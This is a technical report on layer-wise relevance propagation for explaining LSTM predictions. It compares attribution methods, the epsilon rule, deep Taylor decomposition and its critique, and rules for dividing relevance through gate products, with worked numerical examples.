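# Layer-wise relevance propagation for sequence models and the cancelling of positive and negative contributions

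## What does it mean to explain a sequence model's output by its inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. The network computes its output in layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the values below it and applies a fixed activation function to that sum. LRP works backwards through these layers, dividing the output value among the units one layer down and repeating the division until every input has a share. It was introduced in 2015 and first used on feed-forward networks, such as image classifiers, which take in their whole input at once. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended it to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which takes in a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. That memory adds up positive and negative amounts,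 and this report examines the problems their cancelling can cause for LRP.

### Attribution

Suppose a model reads a film review word by word, then returns one score for how strongly the review belongs to the class "negative". An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to that output. It covers only this review and this output, not the model's behavior in general. The model receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Most methods score each number and add up those scores to get one score per word.

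*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) reports LRP scores for an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In two-word phrases like "not good", which the model classed as negative, the negation received 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. Both scores are for the class "negative", so "not" supports that class and "good" counts against it. In phrases like "very good", explained with respect to "very positive", the intensifier received 1.1 and the adjective 4.5. Signs therefore carry much of the information in an attribution, since without them a reader could not tell that "good" counted against the predicted class.

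A contribution score also needs a point of comparison, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) include in their definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Given a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$, an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. They reason that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause. The baseline can be a black image for an image model or an embedding of zeros for a text model.

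### Sensitivity and contribution

How much the output changes when an input changes slightly is one thing. How much of the output is due to that input is another, and the two can rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy model of an investor's capital after ten years:

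$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2, \qquad x_1 = 100{,}000, \quad x_2 = 1{,}000.$$

The output is far more sensitive to $x_2$, since an extra unit of $x_2$ adds 10 to it and an extra unit of $x_1$ adds only 1.05. But the first investment contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000, and the second only 10,000. The sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put new money. Explaining a model's output is normally more like asking where the existing capital came from, which requires the contributions.

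Sensitivity analysis, one of the older ways to explain a network, scores each input by the squared derivative of the output. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon, Samek and Müller point out that these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient (the vector of all the derivatives), not to the output. For a network that detects cars, the scores help explain "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than the more basic question of what makes it a car at all. Squaring also removes the sign, so the scores can't show that the word "good" counted against a negative classification.

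### Three methods for comparison

LRP is one of several ways to compute contributions. Three others serve as points of comparison for it.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input itself:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the investment example, multiplying the gradient by the input returns exactly 105,000 and 10,000. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The scores add up to the output whenever the model is piecewise linear and scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Networks of rectified linear units (units that return their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise) behave this way if they have no bias terms. LSTMs do not, because their gates, which control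 what enters and leaves the memory, use curves that flatten at both ends. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the derivative in these flat regions is close to zero even where the signal matters a great deal.

Occlusion replaces one input by zero, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$R_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

Occlusion scores a word by setting its whole embedding to zero and measuring how the output changes. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied a version of this to sentiment models, including LSTMs. They erased each word and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative because the model did better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82. Occlusion is easy to interpret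 but slow, since every word requires another run of the model.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

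The methods can disagree even on a function with a single input. Take $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient × input gives the input no credit, although the output moved from 0 to 1. Occlusion gives it $1 - 0 = 1$. Integrated gradients also gives it 1, because the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, and the average of one half is multiplied by 2.

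When two inputs interact, even methods that pass this test can give different scores. Let the output be the smaller of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the input that limits the result. Occlusion assigns 1 to each input, because removing either one reduces the output to zero, so its scores add up to 2. The Shapley–Shubik method, which economists use to share out costs, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages each input's effect over every possible order, and assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their own method, integrated gradients, with Shapley–Shubik on this example and acknowledge that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

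Ancona and colleagues asked whether the scores of any group of inputs always add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. They proved that for gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and two further methods, one of them a basic form of LRP, this holds only when the model behaves linearly, in which case all five methods give the same scores. A single score per input cannot record an interaction between inputs. In "not good", the effect of each word depends on the other, so no list of word scores can be the single correct account of the phrase. We can still ask that an attribution's scores add up sensibly, have the right signs, and bear some relation in size to what the model computed.

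### From recurrent networks to the LSTM

In a sequence model, an early word reaches the final score only by way of everything the model computes afterwards. A recurrent network handles a sequence by feeding its own previous output back in. At step $t$ it combines the current input $x_t$ with the output $y_{t-1}$ of the step before:

$$y_t = \sigma(W x_t + U y_{t-1} + b).$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants (the bias), and $\sigma$ is an activation function. All of them stay the same at every step. The survey *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) recommends picturing the network unfolded in time, as a deep network with one layer per step and shared weights. For a ten-word sentence, the unfolded network has ten layers. LRP works backwards through layers, so unfolding a recurrent network allows LRP to be applied to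 it.

If a unit feeds back into itself with weight 0.9, and we ignore the activation function, only $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent, of an input's original effect is left after 50 further steps. With a weight of 1.1, the effect grows more than a hundredfold. The error signals that train the network shrink or grow in the same way, so simple recurrent networks have great difficulty learning that an early word matters to a late result.

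The LSTM, which dates from 1997, gets around the problem with a memory that carries over from one step to the next by addition. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write the standard version as six equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= g(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
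f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
y_t &= o_t \odot h(c_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each quantity is a vector with one entry per memory cell, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory, and the cell input $z_t$ is the new content that can be added to it at step $t$. The three gates have values between 0 and 1, because $\sigma$ is now the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with that range. Each gate multiplies another signal, so a gate at 0 blocks the signal and a gate at 1 lets all of it through. The gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content enters the memory, $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the cell output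 $y_t$. This output goes back into all four weighted sums at the next step, and after the last word it also goes to a final layer that computes the score. The other two activation functions, $g$ and $h$, are usually the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which runs from −1 to 1.

According to *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015), the original LSTM had no forget gate, which was added later so that a cell could reset itself during a long stream of input. To test how much each part matters, Greff and colleagues trained the standard LSTM and eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 runs. No variant was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate and the output activation $h$ were its most critical parts.

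### The memory as a sum of signed terms

The fourth equation is the important one for attribution. If the memory starts at zero and one substitutes the equation into itself step by step, the memory after $T$ steps is

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_T\big) \odot i_t \odot z_t,$$

where the product of forget gates is simply 1 for the last step. Each step adds one term, and the later forget gates shrink it. With every forget gate at 1 the shrinking stops and the memory is a plain sum:

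$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} i_t \odot z_t.$$

This sum gives late words no more weight than early ones. Arras and colleagues observe that a cell that only adds up its inputs in this way is equivalent to a unit that receives the entire sequence as input at once.

In the standard LSTM, term $t$ depends on the earlier words as well as on word $t$, because $i_t$ and $z_t$ both depend on $y_{t-1}$, which in turn depends on all the earlier words. An earlier "not" can therefore change what "good" adds to the memory, which is how the model can respond to word order even though the memory is a sum.

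Gates are never negative, so the term that each step adds has the same sign as the cell input, which can be positive or negative when $g$ is tanh. Suppose that over three steps a cell has input gates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and cell inputs of 0.8, −0.2 and −0.7. The terms are 0.72, −0.10 and −0.56, and the memory ends at 0.06.

This result is reasonable, because a review with good and bad points should leave the memory near the middle. But a method such as LRP has to divide the 0.06 among the three steps. If it does so in proportion to what each step added, the first step receives twelve times the whole amount and the third receives about minus nine times. These shares might accurately reflect strong evidence on both sides, or they might be an artefact of dividing by a number close to zero. It is not obvious how to tell which, or whether to build the memory differently to avoid the question.

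## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide an output among the inputs?

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a set of requirements that more than one formula can satisfy. The main requirement is that the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next.

Take a unit $j$ and the units $i$ in the layer below it. Each lower unit has a value $a_i$ and adds the contribution $a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. With bias $b_j$ and activation function $\phi$, unit $j$ computes

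$$n_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \phi(n_j).$$

LRP starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its output. For a classifier, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from the score of the chosen class before scores are converted into probabilities. Any class can be chosen, so a single document has a separate set of word scores for each class, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains.

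Each unit $j$ then splits its relevance $R_j$ into messages. The message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part that goes to unit $i$ below. Two equations govern the messages:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation follows two rules. Under the first, local conservation, a unit passes down exactly as much relevance as it received. Under the second, a lower unit's relevance is the sum of the messages reaching it from above. Arras and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's first law, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

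Conservation across the whole network follows by adding up the relevance of a layer and swapping the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_j R_j.$$

Neighboring layers therefore have the same total relevance, and applying this layer by layer down to the inputs gives $\sum_i R_i = F(x)$. The procedure takes one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are.

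### The proportional rule

Conservation does not settle how a unit should split its relevance. An equal share for every pixel would satisfy it, and so would giving everything to the first pixel, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues splits the relevance in proportion to the contributions:

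$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{n_j}\, R_j.$$

The activation function does not appear in this formula. It affects how much relevance $R_j$ the unit has, but the split of $R_j$ depends only on the contributions. The rule therefore needs no derivatives, so Bach and colleagues could apply the same idea to an image classifier that contains a discontinuous step.

A small network shows the arithmetic. It has inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs) and no biases:

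$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad h_2 = 2x_1 - 0.5x_2 = 1, \qquad F = h_1 - h_2 = 2.$$

The output has relevance 2. The contributions to it from $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 3 and −1, so $h_1$ receives $\tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 2 = 3$ and $h_2$ receives $\tfrac{-1}{2}\cdot 2 = -1$. The hidden units then split these amounts in the same way. The contributions to $h_1$ are 1 and 2, which sum to 3, and those to $h_2$ are 2 and −1, which sum to 1.

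| Hidden unit | Relevance | Passed to $x_1$ | Passed to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The first input receives a relevance of −1 and the second receives 3, which add up to the output of 2. The lower-right entry of 1 is positive because it combines two minus signs: $x_2$ lowers $h_2$, and $h_2$ lowers the output, so $x_2$ contributes positively to the output through this path.

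Bach and colleagues also consider splitting relevance by the absolute size of the contributions, as an example of what can go wrong. This would give $h_1$ 1.5 and $h_2$ 0.5 at the output. The total is still 2, but $h_2$ now seems to support an output that it reduces. Under such a rule, every input's relevance has the same sign as the output, which they consider unrealistic for many classification problems.

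### What biases and the stabilizer absorb

If we add a bias of 1 to $h_1$, its value rises to 4 and the output rises to 3. $h_1$ now has relevance 4 to pass on, but its inputs contributed only 3 of the 4, so they receive 1 and 2 as before. The final scores are still −1 and 3, which add up to 2, although the output is 3.

The missing 1 belongs to the bias. Arras and colleagues treat a bias as an extra unit whose value is always 1. No units lie below it, so its share of the relevance stays there. In general the inputs of unit $j$ together receive

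$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{n_j}\right).$$

A bias can also make the output smaller than the sum of the input scores. With a bias of −1 in $h_1$, the output is 1, while the input scores still add up to 2. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed to the inputs. In the first case, an equal split would change the scores to −0.5 and 3.5, which add up to the output of 3. However, the scores then include an amount that the network adds regardless of what the inputs are.

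The proportional rule has a more serious weakness. When $n_j$ is close to zero, the fractions have no upper limit. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $n_j$, to move it away from zero. This is the epsilon rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{n_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(n_j)}\, R_j.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ also absorbs some relevance. A unit without a bias passes on a fraction $|n_j|/(|n_j|+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in every layer, the scores in the small network without biases change from −1 and 3 to about −0.81 and 2.71, so their sum is about 5 percent less than the output.

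Researchers use very different values of $\varepsilon$. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001 for a network that answers questions about images. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 to damp units with small weighted sums in a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system with three variables. A unit with a weighted sum of 3 passes on at least 96 percent of its relevance with either value, but a unit with a weighted sum of 0.06 passes on 98 percent with the smaller value and 38 percent with the larger. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the choice of value "kind of arbitrary".

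Samek and colleagues see the loss as useful because it removes relevance from units whose net input is weak and leaves a sparser explanation. But the denominator contains only the sum of the contributions, so the rule treats a unit with tiny contributions the same as one whose large contributions nearly cancel, even though the second may have responded to strong evidence on both sides.

### When LRP equals gradient × input

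In the small network both hidden units are active, so we can write the output directly in terms of the inputs:

$$F = (x_1 + x_2) - (2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = -x_1 + 1.5x_2.$$

The derivatives are −1 and 1.5. Multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives −1 and 3, exactly the scores from LRP.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that this is no coincidence. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, gave a proof by induction that also covers max-pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest of several values. The proof starts at the output, where the relevance is $F$ and the derivative of $F$ with respect to itself is 1. Suppose that in some layer every unit has relevance $R_j = a_j\,\partial F/\partial a_j$. The proportional rule gives the layer below

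$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{n_j}\; a_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}
= a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}
= a_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

The second step works because an active ReLU has $a_j = n_j$, so the two cancel. Inactive units have zero relevance and a zero derivative, so they contribute nothing to either calculation. The last step uses the chain rule. Repeating the argument down to the inputs gives gradient × input.

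The proof requires every activation function to be a ReLU (or another function made of straight pieces through the origin) and every layer to use the proportional rule. The denominators must include the biases, and $\varepsilon$ must be zero or small enough to ignore.

Under these conditions, near-cancellation inside a unit does not make the scores become very large. Suppose the contributions to $h_2$ were 2 and −1.999. Its value would be 0.001, so the fractions would be 2,000 and −1,999. But its relevance would be equally small in magnitude, at −0.001, so it would pass down −2 and 1.999. Gradient × input gives the same result without division, so *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* recommends it as a way to compute the rule without a stabilizer.

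Kindermans and colleagues view the equivalence favorably because a ReLU network acts as a linear function for any one input, and LRP divides up exactly that function. The equivalence also means that LRP shares the weaknesses of gradient × input. For example, gradient × input gives the input no credit for the earlier function $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$. As a network, this function has one hidden ReLU, which is inactive at this point, and an output bias of 1, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the bias and none to the input.

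Shrikumar and colleagues found a practical case of missing credit in a network they trained to recognize DNA sequences containing both of the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. Gradient × input missed the GATA pattern, and LRP with the proportional rule would miss it too.

Kindermans and colleagues tested another weakness by adding noise to images of handwritten digits. Without noise, the proportional rule gave crisp explanations, partly because the black background pixels were zero and so scored zero. The explanations got worse as the noise increased. In their analysis, the rule implicitly assumes that the data contain no noise and every part of the input is informative.

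### Activation functions that bend

An LSTM uses tanh and the logistic sigmoid, so the equivalence does not hold for it. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the epsilon rule, when $\varepsilon$ is negligible, still multiplies each input by something like a derivative, but replaces the slope $\phi'(n)$ with the ratio $\phi(n)/n$ at every activation function.

For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $n$. At $n = 3$ the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.01, but the ratio is about 0.33. LRP therefore gives much more credit than gradient × input to whatever feeds into a saturated tanh unit (one on the flat part of its curve). The ratio stays bounded as $n$ approaches zero, because it approaches 1, the slope of tanh at zero. Ancona and colleagues show that the input scores add up exactly to the change in output from a zero baseline when the network has no biases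 and all its activation functions pass through the origin.

For the logistic sigmoid, the ratio of output to input grows without bound near zero, because the function's value at zero is 0.5. At $n = 0.01$ its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. A unit with such a small input can have substantial relevance but almost no net input to attribute it to. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores on handwritten-digit classifiers with sigmoid units. They suggest that the large ratios cause the scores to concentrate on a few pixels. Their formula also assumes that no unit multiplies two signals together, so it does not cover the gates of an LSTM, which need a separate rule for products.

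### Deep Taylor decomposition

So far, the only reasons to prefer the proportional rule are that it conserves relevance and gives sensible signs. Montavon and colleagues considered the choice of rules in the original LRP work "mainly heuristic" and proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theory for deriving the rules.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slope at a nearby reference point. If the reference point $\tilde{x}$ is a root, meaning that $F(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the expansion is

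$$F(x) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

and each term can serve as the score of one input. A good root is close to the actual input but lacks whatever the network detects. For a network that detects buildings, Montavon and colleagues imagine the same photograph with the building blurred out. In a deep network such points are hard to find, and Samek and colleagues add that the gradients are noisy.

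Deep Taylor decomposition avoids searching for one root for the whole network by making a separate expansion for each unit. It assumes that the relevance of unit $j$ equals its activation multiplied by a constant $c_j$. An active ReLU is linear, so the expansion is exact, and with a root $\tilde{a}$ of the unit the messages are

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = c_j\, w_{ij}\,(a_i - \tilde{a}_i).$$

Every choice of root gives a propagation rule. For example, a unit like $h_2$, with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 2 and −0.5, might have a relevance of 1 to divide between its inputs.

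| Root point | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | In proportion to contributions |
| (0.53, 2.12), the nearest root | 0.94 | 0.06 | In proportion to squared weights |
| (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 | Among positive contributions only |

All three conserve relevance, but they differ on whether the second input counts for or against the unit. Montavon and colleagues choose between roots mainly based on which values the inputs can take. They also want every share to be zero or positive, which assumes that the input contains no contradictory evidence. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold in their experiments, which included text classification. The assumption would also rule out a negative score for "good" in "not good".

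Samek and colleagues fit the epsilon rule into the same scheme. For a unit without a bias, it corresponds to the reference point $\delta a$, a scaled-down copy of the input, with $\delta = \varepsilon/(n_j + \varepsilon)$. This point is not quite a root, and the unit's value there equals the relevance that $\varepsilon$ absorbs. They think the proportional rule gives noisy explanations in deep networks because its root, the origin, is far from the data. The epsilon rule moves the reference point closer to the data.

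### The objection to the theory

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory does not justify the rules. A ReLU network is linear only within limited regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is reliable only if the root and the input lie in the same region. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions.

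They then consider roots that stay fixed when the input changes slightly and roots that move with it. With fixed roots, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root. If the root is zero, this is gradient × input, whose noisiness deep Taylor decomposition was meant to overcome. With moving roots, differentiating one layer's relevance to get the next layer's brings in the derivative of the root. The theory doesn't limit that derivative, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any explanation.

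Sixt and Landgraf also tested where the roots lie, using 1,000 random inputs to a small, randomly initialized three-layer network. Every rule they tried produced some roots outside the input's linear region. For one rule, only 38.7 percent of the roots passed the test for lying in the right region, and 13.9 percent gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so those roots could not explain that output. The network was untrained, so the percentages may not hold for real models, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid roots.

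The main defense, which Samek and colleagues made before this critique, is that treating $c_j$ as constant is a reasonable approximation because it depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. Sixt and Landgraf accept that this could hold locally, as long as the root stays in the same linear region. The defense makes the theory plausible as an approximation, but the method does not guarantee that the root stays in that region.

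The objection does not affect the arithmetic of LRP, because neither the conservation equations nor the proof of equivalence with gradient × input relies on deep Taylor decomposition. However, the theory gives no reason to prefer one conserving rule over another. Such a reason could follow from a mathematical definition of an explanation, but Samek and colleagues acknowledge that none is commonly accepted. The case for a particular rule therefore has to come largely from experiments, especially on tasks where the correct attribution is known in advance.

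## How is relevance passed back through an LSTM, and which rule for the gates works best?

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, so passing relevance back through it requires a rule for products too. Researchers proposed several between 2017 and 2019. In tests on ordinary LSTMs from those years, the simplest rule clearly worked best. It gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

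In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues break the LSTM down into three operations. Linear maps compute the weighted sums that feed the cell input and the gates, such as $W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z$. Products multiply a signal by a gate. Accumulation adds a new term to what remains of the old memory.

For a linear map, the epsilon rule splits the relevance among the current word, the previous output and the bias. The rule also covers accumulation, because $c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ is a sum of two terms. Activation functions have only one input, so they pass their relevance on unchanged. The remaining operations are products, and each memory cell has three of them at every step: the input gate times the cell input, the forget gate times the old memory, and the output gate times $h(c_t)$.

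If a gate of 0.8 multiplies a signal of 0.5, the product is 0.4. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so occlusion would assign 0.4 to each factor, or 0.8 in total. Conservation requires the two shares to sum to 0.4, but the multiplication does not determine how to split it.

### Four rules for a product

Let $a_g$ be the value of the gate, $a_s$ the value of the signal and $a_p = a_g a_s$ their product. A product rule divides the product's relevance $R_p$ into $R_g$ for the gate and $R_s$ for the signal.

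| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all (signal-take-all) | $0$ | $R_p$ |
| LRP-prop (proportional) | $\dfrac{a_g}{a_g + a_s}\,R_p$ | $\dfrac{a_s}{a_g + a_s}\,R_p$ |
| LRP-abs (absolute values) | $\dfrac{\lvert a_g\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert + \lvert a_s\rvert}\,R_p$ | $\dfrac{\lvert a_s\rvert}{\lvert a_g\rvert + \lvert a_s\rvert}\,R_p$ |
| LRP-half (equal split) | $\tfrac12 R_p$ | $\tfrac12 R_p$ |

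The signal-take-all rule comes from the 2017 paper *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, used the proportional rule on a Chinese–English translation system built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler relatives of the LSTM. They gave no separate argument for dividing products this way and supported their method with case studies. In one, the system wrote "the history of the history of the history". The scores for "history" pointed to two Chinese source words and to the English word "the" that the system had just produced. This explanation of the error is plausible, but there was no known correct answer to check it against.

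Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues listed the equal split in *RUDDER* (2018), a method that spreads a late reward over the earlier steps that caused it. They preferred a version of the proportional rule that first rescales both factors to between 0 and 1. LRP-abs appeared in 2019, in Arras and colleagues' comparison of the rules in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

The rules can give very different results. The three terms in the earlier memory cell example were 0.72, −0.10 and −0.56. The first came from an input gate of 0.9 and a cell input of 0.8, and the third from an input gate of 0.8 and a cell input of −0.7. If each term's relevance equals its value, the rules divide the relevance of these two terms as follows.

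| Rule | First term: gate | First term: signal | Third term: gate | Third term: signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.56 |
| LRP-prop | 0.38 | 0.34 | −4.48 | 3.92 |
| LRP-abs | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| LRP-half | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

For the third term, LRP-prop gives a cell input that lowered the memory positive relevance seven times the size of the term. This happens because 0.8 and −0.7 nearly cancel in the denominator, although the network never adds them. Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilizer $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 to keep LRP-prop numerically stable in their sentiment experiments, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules.

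### Reasons to give the gate nothing

A gate that receives no relevance still affects the result. If the input gate is 0.1, the term that enters the memory is a tenth of the cell input. The epsilon rule gives this small term a small share of the memory's relevance, and the signal-take-all rule passes all of that share to the cell input. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* justifies the rule on the grounds that the gate has already determined, in the forward pass, how much of the signal counts. Arras and colleagues add that the LSTM's inventors meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

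Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, arrive at the same rule by treating each gate as a weight that changes from step to step. The product $i_t z_t$ is then an ordinary contribution to the memory, and the epsilon rule alone gives

$$R(z_t) = \frac{i_t z_t}{c_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t)}\,R(c_t).$$

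Arras and colleagues also offer a more formal argument, based on deep Taylor decomposition. They model the relevance of a product as a function of the two weighted sums behind it, $n_g$ for the gate and $n_s$ for the signal:

$$\hat R_p(n_g, n_s) = k\,\sigma(n_g)\tanh(n_s),$$

where $k$ is a constant. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root of this function has $n_s = 0$. The nearest root therefore leaves the gate as it is and moves only the signal. Expanding around the point $(n_g, 0)$ gives one first-order term for each factor:

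$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gate:}\quad & k\,\sigma'(n_g)\tanh(0)\,(n_g - n_g) = 0,\\
\text{signal:}\quad & k\,\sigma(n_g)\tanh'(0)\,(n_s - 0) = k\,\sigma(n_g)\,n_s.
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate's term is zero at every root, not only the nearest one, because it contains $\tanh(0)$.

The signal's term, however, does not equal the available relevance, because it contains $n_s$ where the model has $\tanh(n_s)$. At $n_s = 0.5$ the difference is small, since $\tanh(0.5)$ is 0.46. At $n_s = 2$ the tanh has almost flattened out at 0.96, so the expansion would assign more than twice the available relevance. Like the expansion, the signal-take-all rule gives the gate nothing, but it gives the signal exactly $R_p$. The two match exactly only if the identity or a ReLU replaces tanh.

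*RUDDER* instead expands the product $a_g a_s$ around a point where both factors have the same small value $a$. The first-order terms are $a(a_g - a)$ for the gate and $a(a_s - a)$ for the signal. As $a$ approaches zero, their ratio approaches $a_g : a_s$, which gives the proportional rule, but the terms themselves also approach zero. With $a = 0.01$, a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 0.8, they are 0.0089 and 0.0079, so they account for hardly any of the product, which is 0.72. The derivation also assumes that both factors are positive, which is often false for a tanh cell input.

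The nearest-root argument is stronger than this one for a standard LSTM, but it requires that the signal can be zero. If the cell input used a sigmoid, the model would have no root, and Arras and colleagues suggest a different product rule for that case.

### Passing relevance back through the memory

With a product rule in place, we can follow relevance back through time. Suppose that the output depends on a single memory cell after the last step $T$. The relevance of the cell output $y_T$ goes through the output gate, which takes none of it, and through the activation function $h$ to the cell state $c_T$. Let $m = R(c_T)/c_T$ be the amount of relevance per unit of memory. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the memory divides its relevance between the newest term and the old memory in proportion to their contributions:

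$$R(z_T) = m\,i_T z_T, \qquad R(c_{T-1}) = m\,f_T\,c_{T-1}.$$

The old memory now has $m f_T$ of relevance per unit. Repeating the division one step earlier gives

$$R(z_{T-1}) = m\,f_T\,i_{T-1} z_{T-1}, \qquad R(c_{T-2}) = m\,f_T f_{T-1}\,c_{T-2},$$

and in general

$$R(z_t) = m\,\big(f_{t+1} f_{t+2} \cdots f_T\big)\,i_t z_t.$$

The relevance of a past step is the signed term that the cell stored at that step, multiplied by all the later forget gates and by a constant shared by all steps.

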